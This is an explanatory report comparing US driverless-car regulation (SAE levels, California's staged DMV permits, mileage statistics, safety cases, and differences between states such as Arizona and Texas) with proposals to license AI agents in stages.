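# Staged permits and state-by-state rules for driverless cars as a model for governing AI agents

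## What do driverless cars and AI agents have in common for a regulator?

A driverless car drives itself, within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. Companies now run them as taxis in several American cities, including Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Permission comes mostly from the states, whose rules differ. California issues permits in stages, each allowing more than the last, and companies must supply evidence to get each one. Some other states require little beyond registration and insurance.

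An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that pursues a goal through many actions, such as browsing, making payments or running code, with little human direction. Several proposals would license agents in stages, like driverless cars, which have been on the road long enough to offer some evidence of how staged licensing works in practice.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy, which people often confuse. It defines agency as the capacity to act on an intention, which grows with the tools an agent can use, and autonomy as the extent to which the developer has designed the agent to work without its user. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency, while the opposite is true of an agent that has a browser and a code editor but must stop for advice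 at every step.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" grades autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its running example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the middle level, the agent draws up the plan, does the reading and comes back for guidance; the user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take over the work. The model and its tools are the same in both cases. If autonomy is a design choice, a regulator can in principle make a particular level of it a condition of a licence.

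### Levels, operating domains and safe stops

The car industry grades its machines in a similar way. The usual scale, which federal regulators also use, comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. The levels differ in what the human still has to do.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
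|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Does all the driving, in set conditions | Takes over when the system asks | Driving in a freeway traffic jam |
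| 4 | Does all the driving and handles its own failures, in set conditions | Nothing | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | The same, in all conditions a human could manage | Nothing | None on sale |

For the law, the big step is from Level 3 to Level 4. A Level 3 system that runs into trouble prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. A Level 4 system must be able, without human help, to bring the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot go on. In one of the standard's examples, a car whose system fails in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. The definition also covers a car that halts in its own lane, so a stop can technically count as safe even if the car is blocking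 a fire engine.

A Level 4 car has to do all this only inside its operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and road types its maker designed it for. These domains vary widely. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that stays on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A taxi that covers a whole city day and night is also Level 4. The public would therefore learn very little about what a permit allowed if it named the level but not the domain.

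The standard assigns levels by the role the designer intends for the system, regardless of how well it performs, and sets no performance requirements. Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* that the standard is a taxonomy and doesn't specify how to test a system or prove it safe. A Level 4 car can therefore drive badly, and a highly autonomous agent can also do its job badly, so a regulator might want evidence of how well either one performs before allowing it to operate.

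### Who regulates what

American law traditionally splits the road in two. The federal government regulates the vehicle, and the states regulate the driver.

At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for parts such as brake hoses, mirrors and airbags. It does not approve new models before sale. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if something looks wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), the agency's investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, and it can require a recall if it finds a defect or an unreasonable safety risk. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact.

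States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set insurance rules. If a federal standard covers an aspect of vehicle performance, any state standard on that aspect must be identical to it. This restriction does not apply where no federal standard exists, and there are hardly any federal standards for automated driving. The Congressional Research Service notes that 43 states had enacted some law on automated vehicles by February 2026. A map in MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026) shows 26 states allowing full deployment as of April, while others allow only testing.

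The result is a patchwork in which neighbouring jurisdictions have different rules for the same technology. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, studied ten jurisdictions and sorted most of them into three groups. Georgia and North Carolina apply only general requirements such as registration and insurance. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a self-certification filed with the state, and reports once the cars are running. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require authorization before the cars can operate, though California's programme is far more demanding than Texas's.

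Traditionally, the federal government regulates a car's equipment and states regulate its driver. A driverless car's software could count as either, because the skill of driving is built into the product.

If a driving system is equipment, NHTSA should have standards for how it drives, but the agency has none. The Congressional Research Service lists eleven rules on automated vehicles that NHTSA has taken up since 2018. As of March 2026, the agency had finished one, which covers protecting occupants in a crash. According to Buckley and colleagues, NHTSA acknowledged in December 2024 that the data, methods and metrics for a comprehensive safety standard did not yet exist.

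If the automated system is instead treated as the driver, someone has to hold the licence and pay the fines. In 2019 the national commission that drafts model state laws proposed that a company declare itself the "automated driving provider" for a set of vehicles and become their legal driver. The state could suspend or revoke the vehicles' registrations if the company broke the rules. States have adopted this model unevenly.

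In practice, the federal vehicle regulator, NHTSA, also supervises some driving, and states also regulate some equipment. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox builds a taxi with no steering wheel, which cannot meet standards written for human drivers. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted up to 2,500 of these vehicles in each of two years. *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* (Roy, 2026) reports that the agency also required extra reports on crashes and on cars stopping inappropriately in the road, and said it would adjust the conditions according to how the vehicles behave. Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Texas regulates equipment as well, by requiring driverless cars to carry a recording device.

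Self-certification is also under some strain. In September 2026 Techdirt reported that NHTSA was investigating Tesla, which had put its Cybercab taxi into service in Austin without using the exemption process that Zoox went through. The cars were on the street before the agency had decided whether they complied.

### Hard to test, easy to change

Driverless cars and AI agents are hard to regulate for the same reasons. Both act without a person approving each step, and both can change suddenly when the developer ships new software. No test before release can cover every situation they will encounter.

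Suppose human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, a little below the actual American rate. A company would then need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with the usual statistical confidence, that its cars were less deadly. A driverless fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a probability of e^(−n/100,000,000) of covering n miles without a death, which falls below 5 percent at about that distance. No company can drive that far before it gets permission to drive. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner, but still mostly on public roads.

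The Congressional Research Service points out that frequent software updates make miles without a crash a weaker measure of safety, since the new version may perform differently from the one that drove the miles. Ahsan and colleagues conclude that, when issuing permits, one-time approval suits a machine that stays the same, and periodic certification cannot keep track of one that changes. Updates also help the regulator, because some companies have carried out recalls by sending new software to the cars over the air, which is much quicker than calling them into a garage.

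AI agents pose a similar difficulty. Their developers can swap the underlying model or add a tool at any time, and the websites and programs that agents use also change without warning. Agents have no agreed equivalent of the mile, either. Feng and colleagues cite scholars who hold that autonomy makes harms both more important and harder to anticipate, partly because it is harder to trace who is accountable for what an AI system did.

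A staged permit is one way to deal with this. Instead of settling the matter in advance, the regulator allows a small amount of use, monitors the results, and then allows more or withdraws permission, as California did with the driverless-taxi company Cruise in 2023. If nobody collects the results, or nobody is prepared to withdraw a permit, the stages only delay wider use.

### Laboratories or a race

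American legal thought has two standard answers to what happens when fifty states each regulate in their own way, and Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote the classic wording of both. In a 1932 dissent, he described a state as a laboratory that can try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. A year later, he wrote that states had competed to attract corporations by relaxing their company law, and he called this a race of "laxity".

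On the laboratory view, the patchwork is useful because states try different rules, everyone sees the results, and the better rules and safer designs spread. On the race view, companies take their cars to whichever state has the loosest rules, and states relax their rules to get or keep the business.

The reasons for a rule change and its timing are better evidence of which view is right than whether the rules became looser or stricter. A state may relax its rules because it learned from trials that went well elsewhere, or tighten them because of a frightening video without having learned anything.

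The view of states as laboratories would be well supported if a state changed a rule and cited another state's experience as the reason, or if a company fixed a fault exposed in one city and installed the fix everywhere. This kind of learning also requires someone to record the results. Ahsan and colleagues classify Georgia and North Carolina as imposing no reporting duty of their own, so the lessons from their roads depend on federal crash reports and what the companies happen to disclose.

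The view that states race to loosen their rules needs evidence that companies choose lenient states over strict ones that are otherwise as attractive, and that legislators loosen rules after losing business or in the hope of winning it. The first is hard to show because states differ in more than their rules. Buckley and colleagues cite an industry map that puts nearly all American testing and deployment in the southern half of the country. Some southern states have permissive rules, but they also have very little snow, so the map alone is not enough to tell whether the rules or the weather attracted companies.

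Incidents should be the best test of the two views. When one state suspends a company after a serious crash, the laboratory view predicts that other states will ask what went wrong and want to see the repair, while the race view predicts that the company will send its cars to a more welcoming state that asks few questions.

Two recent changes show how hard it can be to tell whether a state is racing to the bottom. Texas, long a relaxed state, began requiring authorization for driverless cars in September 2025, as deployment grew and safety concerns emerged. A state in such a race would not be expected to add requirements, but Texas wasn't risking much, because the requirements are brief, state law still bars cities from adding their own rules, and the companies had already arrived. Michigan removed its permit systems to remain flexible, according to Ahsan and colleagues. That looks more like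 a race, but a state can want flexibility without trying to attract a company, and showing a race would take evidence that a company actually responded.

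## What must a company show at each stage, and how much does it prove?

In California, a company needs three permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to take a driverless car from testing to ordinary business. One allows testing with a safety driver at the wheel, another allows testing with nobody at the wheel, and the third allows deployment, which means operating outside a test programme. To sell rides, the company also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission.

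### How the rules developed

The state legislature opened public roads to testing in 2012, and in 2014 the DMV issued its first rules, which covered only cars with a test driver. Autoblog (2014) reported that companies had to put those drivers through a defensive driving course and take out $5 million in insurance before they could get a one-year permit, which cost $150 and covered 10 vehicles and 20 drivers.

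In April 2018 the DMV added permits for driverless testing and for deployment. Companies had to declare an operating domain, give the police a plan for dealing with the cars, and keep a communication link between each car and a remote operator. They did not have to complete a set amount of driving at one stage before applying for the next, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. Cruise and Waymo both got their permits under the 2018 rules, so their record comes from a system with no fixed mileage between stages.

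The DMV adopted the current rules on 28 April 2026, about twenty months after its first draft. Each phase of testing now has a minimum mileage. Every applicant must describe a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Remote staff must meet separate standards. Companies can now apply for permits for trucks over 10,000 pounds, which the 2018 rules excluded. The two-year fee for 10 vehicles and 20 drivers has risen to $3,600.

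### The permits in order

**Testing with a safety driver.** A company must first test its cars under controlled conditions that imitate each intended operating domain as closely as practicable, and must itself conclude that they are safe for public roads. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing then requires it to send the DMV its safety case, proof that it can pay $5 million in damages, its driver training course, and a list of its vehicles with each one's software version. Test drivers must have held a licence for three years with almost no violations, and have no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. The DMV has ten business days to say whether the application is complete, and then reviews its substance. The permit lasts two years. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not take money for it.

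**Driverless testing.** At this stage a company can remove the safety driver but still cannot charge for rides. To qualify, it must first cover 50,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads throughout the operating domain. Vehicles that go no faster than 25 miles an hour need only 10,000. Trucks need 500,000, of which up to 400,000 may be driven in other states. The company reports the crashes, hard braking and system failures of the previous year and explains how the car reaches a safe stop when something breaks. It must also notify local authorities in writing of the roads, dates and hours of testing, though it does not need their consent. Emergency services must be able to reach someone at the company within 30 seconds, and the company must order its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request.

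When nobody is in the driver's seat, remote staff do more of the work. The DMV distinguishes remote assistants, who advise a car in a situation it cannot handle, from remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time. Remote drivers need an individual permit and a driving record as clean as a test driver's. Remote assistants need a driver's licence and training for each kind of request they handle. The DMV told the Assembly's committee that a foreign licence counts, so assistants can work abroad. The company must explain how it decides the number of assistants on duty, but the rules set no ratio of staff to cars. A driverless test mile can therefore include a lot of human help, and the resulting safety record partly reflects the work of remote staff.

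**Deployment.** Before a driverless deployment, a company must complete another 50,000 miles of driverless testing, or 500,000 for a truck. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, puts the total test miles required at 100,000 for a light vehicle and a million for a truck. The company must also fit a recorder that keeps at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision, and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its operating domain. The DMV gives the public 30 days' notice before it approves a driverless deployment. It must approve the deployment if the application is complete and the testing convinces it that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define this phrase.

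A deployment permit stays valid until the California DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, according to the DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment. Of the three permits, it allows the most and is the only one a company never has to renew. Instead of requiring renewal, the DMV relies on regular reports and on its power to suspend, revoke or, since 2026, restrict a permit.

**Passenger service.** The Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates limousines and companies such as Uber, decides whether a company can carry passengers and charge them. It created pilot permits for free rides in 2018 and deployment permits, which allow fares, in 2020. Each type has one version for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without, and an applicant must already hold the matching DMV permit. To offer paid driverless rides, a company must submit a passenger safety plan, and the commissioners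 vote on it.

Because the DMV requires companies only to notify local authorities, cities have taken their objections to the commission. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the commission to refuse Waymo permission to charge for rides across the city, citing emergency calls about cars blocking traffic, sometimes for hours. The commission approved the expansion that August. The DMV's 2026 rules did not change the commission's requirements.

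Few companies have reached the final permit stage. In June 2026, by the Assembly's count, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Six had received a permit for driverless testing, and three for driverless deployment. These figures don't show whether the DMV's requirements screened out weak systems, since many companies ran out of money or interest before applying for the next permit.

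### What 50,000 miles can establish

The mileage minimum looks like the most objective test in the whole process. Its value depends on how much a clean run can establish.

The formula used earlier for deaths also works for injury crashes, if they happen at random at a constant average rate of r per mile. The probability that a car covers n miles without one is e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper bound on r is the rate that makes this probability 5 percent. If the true rate were any higher, the car would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of covering n miles without an injury crash. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives r = 2.996/n, which statisticians round to 3/n.

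For 50,000 miles without an injury crash, 3/n gives an upper limit of 60 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2023) puts the human rate at about 2.8 per million miles in the cities where Waymo was operating. A company that finishes a phase without an injury crash has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, only that its cars' injury crash rate is less than about 21 times the human rate.

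The table gives the bound for several distances, along with the chance that each of two hypothetical drivers would cover that distance without an injury crash. One driver has the human rate of 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, and the other has ten times that rate.

| Test miles without an injury crash | Upper bound, injury crashes per million miles | Chance that a driver at the human rate has a clean run | Chance that a driver ten times worse has a clean run |
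|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 120 | 93% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 60 | 87% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 76% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 6% | Practically none |

A clean 50,000-mile phase provides some evidence of safety. If a regulator initially thinks a car is equally likely to be as safe as a human driver or ten times as dangerous, a clean phase should shift the odds to about 78 to 22 in the car's favour. The phase would catch some very dangerous systems, but a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would still have a one in four chance of passing. To show by a clean run that its cars beat the human rate, a company would need about 1.07 million miles, more than twenty times the length of a phase.

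A crash during the phase is also weak evidence that a system is unsafe. A system that crashes as often as human drivers do has a 13 percent chance of at least one injury crash in 50,000 miles, so failing a company for a single crash would shut out a fair number of good systems. The DMV has sensibly set no maximum number of crashes, but this means a company meets the mileage rule just by driving the distance, and the DMV then has to judge what happened along the way.

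For trucks the bound is tighter, at 6 injury crashes per million miles for each 500,000-mile phase. The right comparison would be with human truck drivers on the same roads, and freeways have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets.

Adding the two phases together is also a problem, because in the first one a trained person sits at the wheel to prevent the crashes that the calculation counts. A clean record in that phase shows that the car and its safety driver are safe together, but it is much weaker evidence that the car is safe by itself.

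An accident in October 2021 shows the kind of fault that the first phase can miss. A driverless Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the Assembly's paper, a rounding error had caused a diagnostic check to indicate that the car was in the wrong place, and the driving system shut itself down less than 2.5 seconds before the impact. A safety driver would have had a chance to grab the wheel, and the fault might then have been treated as just another takeover. The DMV withdrew the driverless permit, and federal regulators accepted Pony.ai's code fix as a sufficient remedy for the three affected cars.

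### The calculation for deaths

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, contains the best-known version of the calculation for deaths. At the actual American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to drive it.

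That was the favourable case, in which nobody dies. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent of its true value would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. They called for other ways to demonstrate safety and for rules that regulators could adapt as evidence came in.

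A fleet of 100 cars seemed large in 2016. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California alone from 2023 through the third quarter of 2025, which is plenty for comparing its injury rates with those of human drivers. But a company only reaches that mileage after it has permission to deploy, so the DMV still has to issue the permit without knowing whether the car will kill fewer people than human drivers do.

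### Why the DMV stopped counting takeovers

If crashes are too rare to measure in testing, regulators can count something more common. For years the California DMV counted disengagements, which were moments when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to switch it off and take control. Companies with testing permits reported their disengagements and mileage every year, and the press used the figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The last of these reports, released in February 2026, covered more than 9 million test miles (California DMV, 2026).

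A company's disengagement figure depended heavily on how it chose to test. A company that told its drivers to step in at the first doubt would report more disengagements than one that told them to wait. Testing on quiet suburban streets produced fewer than testing in a busy city centre. Companies also had some say in what counted, because they judged whether safety had required a takeover. They could simulate what the car would have done if left alone and leave out the harmless cases.

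The league tables made this worse. A company could look better in them by telling its test drivers to intervene less, which makes testing more dangerous. The reports also covered only driving under testing permits, so they left out the commercial driving that the public was most exposed to.

In 2026 the DMV dropped the count. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the count "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies had lobbied for a narrower measure, and the DMV adopted one. They must now report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably, "irrespective of the results of simulations" of what would have happened next. A company can no longer leave out a case because a simulation showed that no harm would have followed.

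The DMV also collects reports on two new kinds of event. One is hard braking during testing, defined as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The other is immobilization, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to drive it away or retrieve it. For each immobilization, companies have to report where the car stopped, for how long, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

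These are better measures because they describe what the car did on the road and leave less to the company's discretion. They still have gaps. It is doubtful whether misjudging a cyclist counts as a malfunction if the system worked as its programmers intended. Companies must report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more, which leaves out many streets where people walk and cycle. Once a driverless taxi service has its deployment permit, the company no longer has to report hard braking, only crashes, immobilizations and miles driven.

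### What a safety case adds

Road miles are a poor way to learn about rare hazards. A car may cover 50,000 miles without meeting a child who runs out from between two parked vans. On a test track or in simulation, engineers can stage that scene a thousand times, in the rain, at dusk and with one sensor broken. In a safety case, a company can use these test results to support a claim, such as that the car will stop for a child who appears suddenly. The company also argues that the tests resemble the streets where the car will operate.

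The DMV lists 14 elements that a safety case must address. They include the operating domain, cybersecurity, maintenance, the company's methods for finding dangerous situations it has not yet thought of, and the average and longest delay on the link between the car and its remote assistants. If the company thinks an element does not apply, it must say why. The DMV may bring in outside experts to help review the safety case.

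California gives no permit to a company without a safety case, which goes well beyond the federal arrangement. For nearly a decade NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator, has invited companies to publish safety self-assessments. Inside Global Tech describes these as mostly high-level narratives, which the agency neither approves nor comments on. Texas's brief authorization is also much lighter than California's process.

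However, companies only have to describe their safety case and how their evidence supports it. They don't have to submit all the evidence, which the DMV considered too technical and voluminous to demand. The DMV also accepts that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so each company explains which standards and methods it used. Officials therefore have to judge the company's argument partly from its own summary of its tests, even though the company has the most to gain from approval. The value of their review depends heavily on whether the DMV has staff or consultants who can spot what the company left out.

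In *Developing Danger*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that regulators should "delegate the safety case" to the developer for technologies whose failure could badly hurt people who never chose to use them. The developer would define how well its system should perform, and then show that it meets that standard. The developer knows the system best, and a regulator's detailed standard for a young technology is likely to favour one design over another or to be out of date within a few years.

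Smith's safeguard is to make the process public. The developer would publish a safety case documenting its design, testing and monitoring, along with what it planned to do as it learned from cars already on the road. The regulator and other interested parties would comment, and the developer would have to answer in public. The regulator would decide whether the case was reasonable only after this exchange. The developer would then certify that its product lived up to the case and could start selling it.

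California requires a safety case but leaves out most of the publicity in Smith's procedure. Companies may black out confidential business information in what they file. The public gets 30 days' notice before a driverless deployment, but the company does not have to reply to outside criticism of its safety case. A rival engineer or a city fire department might notice a weak step in the reasoning that the DMV's reviewers missed, but the DMV's process gives them no formal way to point it out. Companies would object that full publication gives away trade secrets, and some of the detail surely is secret. Smith's procedure would still work with a good deal blacked out, as long as the main claims and the reasons for them stayed visible.

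"Reasonable" in Smith's scheme is about as vague as California's "unreasonable risk". Smith considers this vagueness an advantage, because what counts as reasonable will change as the technology improves. But two regulators could read the same safety case and disagree, and they would have no numerical threshold to resolve the disagreement.

### What a software update does to earlier miles

Software updates weaken these figures further, because the DMV counts the company's total miles and doesn't require one version of the software to have driven them all. Suppose a company completes its 50,000 miles with ten versions, at 5,000 miles each. The last version's own record is 5,000 clean miles, which puts the upper bound on its injury crashes at 600 per million miles. The other 45,000 miles are evidence of its safety only if each update left the car at least as safe as before.

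It is often fair to assume that miles driven before a software update are still good evidence about the new version, because companies update software mainly to fix faults, and they rerun their old tests before each release. But an update that improves how a car handles roadworks can make something else worse, and that problem would not show up in the miles driven before the update.

A company with a driverless testing or deployment permit must seek new approval for seven kinds of change: the level of automation, the type of road, the area, the hours or days of operation, the conditions it agreed to avoid, the vehicle model, and any increase in top speed of more than 15 miles an hour. For a light vehicle, such a change normally requires another 25,000 test miles. New software is not on the list, so a company can replace all of its driving software without a new application.

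The DMV requires companies to update their software when safety calls for it, but it doesn't send them back to the start after each update, because that would discourage them from fixing faults quickly. Instead, it records the software version on testing applications so that it can link risks to particular versions, according to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), and it can ask for the version number after an incident. It can also suspend a deployment permit at once if a company adds undisclosed self-driving functions. This should help the DMV trace a bad update after it has caused trouble.

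### The model of drug trials

The strictest answer to the update problem is to regulate driverless cars like medicines, which London and Danks, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). Ordinary vehicle standards work because each part has to perform in known conditions. A brake, for example, must stop the car within a set distance. A driverless car has to work out what situation it is in before it can choose what to do, and no one can list all the situations in advance. London and Danks compare it to a new drug, which doctors give to varied patients without knowing everything that affects how it works.

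Regulators deal with that ignorance by approving drugs in stages, and London and Danks propose three for cars:

- Early testing takes place in simulation and on closed courses, where engineers deliberately push the system until it fails, to learn where its limits are.
- Transitional testing moves to real roads under close monitoring, starting in easy conditions and adding difficulty step by step.
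- Confirmatory testing measures how reliable the system is in uncontrolled conditions, at first with trained engineers supervising, and the monitoring continues after approval, as it does for a medicine.

California's permits follow a similar sequence, but London and Danks want tests designed to make the car face particular situations. They call a claim such as two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative" because it leaves out where the car drove and what it encountered there. California partly addresses this by requiring companies to spread their miles throughout the operating domain, but it does not specify how many of those miles should involve school buses, fog or a police officer directing traffic.

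They also define the thing to approve more broadly than a car or a program, as an "ensemble" of hardware, software and assumptions about where and how people will use it. A delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots is one ensemble, and the same truck with the same software is another if it can be sent to any address in a city. The regulator should evaluate the ensemble again whenever any part of it changes, including the code. California's list of seven changes covers wider use of the same truck quite well but leaves out changes to the code.

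The comparison with drugs is weakest on this point. A pill has the same chemistry after approval as in its trial, so the results stay relevant for decades. A company that ships new driving software every few weeks could not complete a full round of trials for each version. To be workable, the proposal would need to sort updates by how much they could affect safety and require new evidence for the serious ones. Deciding which updates are serious would be hard for the regulator, which would get most of its information from the company.

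London and Danks accept that their system would slow development. They also doubt it would be politically easy, because a few companies would bear the burden while the benefits would be spread thinly over everyone else. They envision a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, with the power to make a company disclose all its data from design and testing. California's DMV instead accepts a description of the evidence.

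The objection London and Danks take most seriously is ethical. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, who signs a consent form, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car has not agreed to anything and may not know that an experiment is going on. London and Danks concede this, but reply that some faults will only show up on real roads, so the public will be part of the test under any system that lets the cars out at all. They argue that people are better protected if someone is watching the results and has the authority to stop the testing.

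## Did companies and states race to the most permissive rules?

Getting through California's permits can take a company years and millions of test miles, most of which it could avoid by starting in another state. Judging whether this set off a race requires knowing which states are actually lenient, and the usual labels are unreliable.

### Three models of state regulation

Ahsan and colleagues group states into three tiers: baseline legal compliance, self-certification with oversight, and a permit before operation. Each tier generally adds to the requirements of the one below.

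| Jurisdiction | Model | What a company does before operating | How the authority can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Baseline compliance | Registers the cars, in Georgia or another state, and insures them | No special procedure |
| Washington | Self-certification | Declares compliance, proves insurance, gives the police a plan | Not specified |
| Arizona | Self-certification | Files a written declaration and a police plan | Can suspend or restrict registrations if the company fails to certify a repair |
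| Texas | Permit | Signs a declaration and confirms that the state police have its emergency plan | Can suspend or restrict the permit if the company fails to certify a repair |
| Pennsylvania | Permit | Submits a safety management plan and proves insurance | Can act if the company breaks the conditions it certified |
| California | Permit | Works through the staged permits | Can suspend, revoke or restrict a permit |
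| District of Columbia | Permit | Gets a permit and keeps a safety driver at the wheel | Can keep cars off particular roads |

The top tier is an odd mix, and Texas fits it least well. The District of Columbia requires a person at the wheel, so it does not allow driverless operation at all. Pennsylvania appears among the permit states, but Ahsan and colleagues also describe its system as self-certification with elaborate guidelines.

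According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company applies online by giving basic contact information and acknowledging several requirements. Its vehicles must be able to obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. They must also carry a recording device, comply with federal law, and be properly registered and insured. The company pays no fee, and the authorization never expires. Texas sets no minimum test mileage and does not ask for a safety case.

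The department also must approve any application that contains the required statements, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of Senate Bill 2807, the 2025 law that created the system. An official who doubted that a car could stop safely would have no obvious ground for rejecting the application.

The department also cannot act quickly once the cars are on the road. It can intervene on safety grounds only when a car's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It must then send the company its evidence and allow a reasonable period for a repair. The company certifies that it has fixed the problem and explains how. The department can suspend or restrict the authorization only if the company fails to do so. The company gets the authorization back automatically if the state does not hold a requested hearing within 60 days. However, the department can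 suspend a company immediately for failing to keep its paperwork up to date.

Arizona works in much the same way. The company declares that its cars comply, and the state steps in if it finds a car unsafe and the company does not certify that it has fixed the problem. Texas has usefully added a public list of vehicles and made it an offence to run a commercial driverless service without authorization, with each day counted as a separate offence. But California's DMV can reject a company because its safety evidence is too weak, while Texas cannot, and Arizona does not issue approvals at all.

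### Arizona's invitation to Uber

Doug Ducey, Arizona's governor from 2015, openly competed for the industry. In August 2015 he signed an executive order opening certain public roads to self-driving tests. *The Wild, Wild West*, DeArman's law-review study of Arizona's policy, lists the order's four conditions, none of which concerned how well the car drove. The operator had to work for the developer or have its authorization. Someone had to monitor the car and be able to direct it, the operator needed an American driving licence, and the owner had to show that it could pay for damage.

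A dispute between Uber and California gave Ducey a chance to attract the company to Arizona. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving cars without the state's testing permit, which then cost $150. Uber argued that cars under constant human supervision did not count as autonomous. After one of the cars ran a red light, the DMV cancelled their registrations and Uber stopped. On 22 December Ducey publicly welcomed the company, saying "California may not want you, but we do," and Uber took the cars to Arizona.

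Uber left California over a permit rule, and the governor of a more lenient state advertised for its business, which is unusually direct evidence of a race. But the rule was probably not much of a burden, since Uber refused the permit in December 2016, then applied for it and got it in March 2017. The dispute seems to have been more about whether California had any say over the tests than about the cost of complying.

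Other places competed too. The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* reports that state lawmakers often believe they are competing with other states for development and growth. Pittsburgh asks companies to report each year on their testing, including how many jobs it supports, and uses the figures to publicize those jobs.

By March 2018, companies including Waymo, Intel, Uber and GM had more than 600 self-driving cars in Arizona, according to The Next Web's *States are competing to get autonomous vehicles on the road* (2018), an opinion piece about what it calls an "interstate arms race". On 1 March, Governor Ducey signed a second order, allowing cars to drive with nobody inside. California had approved its own rules for driverless testing days earlier. The article treats the timing as a sign of competition but acknowledges that it may be a coincidence.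 Either way, California, the stricter state, was also opening its roads to driverless cars while still requiring permits.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Seventeen days after Ducey's second order, an Uber test car travelling at 38 miles an hour hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's operator, who was in the driver's seat, had apparently been watching a television show on a phone moments before the crash.

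The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking. Uber disabled that function when its own computer was driving, to make the car less erratic, and relied on the operator to step in. According to Uber's early account, as DeArman relates it, the software detected Herzberg but too readily classified objects in the road as harmless, as it would a floating plastic bag. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system's designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

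In 2019 the Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by the phone. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of safeguards against the inattention that develops when automation usually works. It listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

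It is unclear whether stricter rules would have saved Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. California's rules for tests with a safety driver would have made Uber train its operators and report how often they took over. They would not have made Uber leave the Volvo's built-in automatic braking on or put a second person in the car. Uber also held a California permit by then, so it could legally have run the same kind of test in San Francisco. Arizona had no one whose job was to ask how Uber made sure its operators were paying attention, but a California official might not have asked either.

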